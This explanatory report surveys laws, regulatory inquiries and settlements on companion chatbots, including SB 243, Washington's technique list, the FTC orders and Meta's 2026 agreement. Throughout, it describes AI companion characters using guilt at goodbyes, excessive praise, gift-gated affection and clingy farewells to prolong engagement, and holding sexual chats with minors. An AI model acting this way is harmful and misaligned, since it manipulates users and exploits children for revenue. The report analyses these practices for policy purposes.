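Rules about minors can remove them entirely from a firm's revenue calculations, but only if the firm knows which users are minors. App stores give little help with this. Rijo reports that the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io found that 60% of 4,346 companion apps had store ratings that made them accessible to minors. More than a thousand listings in Apple's store were rated 4+, which is for apps with no objectionable material. Developers themselves supply the information behind these ratings.

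An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take steps to prevent companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

Rules about techniques most closely match the behaviour researchers have recorded. Washington's list for minors includes excessive praise intended to prolong use, prompts to return for emotional support, guilt or loneliness in response to a goodbye, and purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going. The last item would apply to the lighthouse keeper character who was curt until the user sent a gift.

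Penalties can outweigh the gains from such techniques. In the earlier example, a clingy character earned an advertising firm an extra $1.50 per user. SB 243 lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation. If a ban on clinging had the same minimum, the firm would lose money on the technique once more than about one user in 670 collected. But very few users might sue, because they would have to notice the technique, recognise it as unlawful and find a lawyer.

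China's draft rules would apply such limits to adults as well. Besides restricting design goals, they would require firms to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and forbid them to obstruct a user who wants to leave an emotional companionship service. MiniMax would be an unusually good company to study under such rules because it runs Xingye in China and Talkie abroad. Auditors could say goodbye to characters on both apps before and after the rules took effect and see whether only Xingye changed.

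Nobody has yet published a comparison of that kind for any of these laws, and several are too recent for one. The best evidence that legal pressure works is that Character.AI and Meta restricted minors' access while facing lawsuits. Both companies excluded the users who created the legal risk and left the characters unchanged for adults.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after launch, and what they do with users' conversations.

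The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could fill several gaps in company filings. For example, a firm might have to explain whether it compares versions of a character by revenue, minutes of use or some measure of how users are doing.

These studies are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companions would appear in mid-2029, and the firms would have replaced their models many times by then. The FTC could still use what it learns to open an investigation sooner.

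State attorneys general have moved faster. Before their agreement with Meta, they had made demands of chatbot firms over sycophancy and sexual conversations with children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Texas Attorney General formally demanded information from companies whose chatbots presented themselves as therapeutic tools. His office argued that the chatbots claim confidentiality while the terms of service allow the companies to log conversations and use them for targeted advertising.

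That argument applies directly to how Meta earns money from chats. If the law required a character to tell users, before they confided in it, that the conversation could help select advertisements, some would probably confide less, and Meta would lose some of the information that makes the conversations valuable.

### Does the August 2026 agreement reach AI characters?

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the California Attorney General's official summary of Meta's agreement with the attorneys general, does not mention AI characters. Neither does the list of terms that Meta (2026) published. The lawsuit, filed in 2023, concerned features of Facebook and Instagram such as notifications and personalised feeds.

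A federal judge entered the judgment on the day of the announcement, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Accounts differ on whether there were 51 or 52 attorneys general because Meta's total includes Texas, which reached a separate agreement, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*.

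Meta put its characters in direct messages, which are exempt from the two time limits and from the muting of notifications during school hours. Two other terms might still apply if the characters return for teenagers. Meta must show teenagers a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous screen time, and direct messages are not listed as exempt from this requirement. The California Attorney General reports that Meta is also barred from making misleading statements about its safety features, which could cover claims about a new, safer set of characters.

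The agreement does address a problem that competition creates. If only one platform limits teenagers' time, its rivals can capture the time it gives up. Meta will therefore pay about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching sums (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). If they do, the default limit falls from two hours a day to one hour per app. Companion makers are not part of this arrangement, so a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can still open a companion app.

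The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that the agreement does not change Meta's advertising business. It describes design that holds young people's attention as "the business model working as intended". This is largely right, though a time limit does reduce what Meta can earn from a teenager's attention. The agreement does not limit chats with AI characters, so it lacks even this indirect effect on companions.

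New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has a court order against romantic chatbot conversations with minors. In August he was also drafting a state law to extend child-safety protections to AI chatbots, as Gioino reports.

### Free speech, age checks and the meaning of manipulation

A companion chatbot acts mainly through words, so American laws about its behaviour are open to challenge under the First Amendment. Calvert notes the criticism that some of Meta's concessions would be unconstitutional if a statute required them. A company can agree in a settlement to terms a legislature could not impose, but most companion makers have not signed one.

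The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. A ban on sexual chats with children therefore looks easier to defend than a ban on excessive praise. In an early ruling in Megan Garcia's case, the judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but the ruling offers limited guidance because the parties settled before an appeal court could review it. Rules about when an app may send notifications, or what it may charge for, would probably be safer in court because they regulate the firm's conduct more than its characters' words.

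To protect minors, platforms also have to work out which users are minors. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Gioino that Meta's agreement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance". Some children have also fooled age-estimation software by drawing on facial hair. The agreement limits how long Meta may keep the data it uses to check ages, according to ComplexDiscovery. Such limits matter even more for companions, because an identity document could link a real name to months of conversations about sex, illness or a failing marriage.

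Manipulation is also hard to define. "I missed you today" may comfort a widower but pressure a teenager. The test in SB 1119, California's draft bill on sycophancy, was whether flattery had the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. Proving purpose usually requires a firm's internal documents, and proving effect requires its usage data.

A list of forbidden techniques, like Washington's, is easier to check, because an auditor can say goodbye to the chatbot a thousand times and count the replies that use one. But a firm can switch to a technique that isn't on the list. For example, "One more thing", the most effective farewell in the experiments, expresses no guilt, loneliness or distress. A regulator with access to the firm's A/B tests could check whether the firm had compared farewells, which one it had kept, and how many more users were still chatting at one in the morning, without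 having to define the technique.
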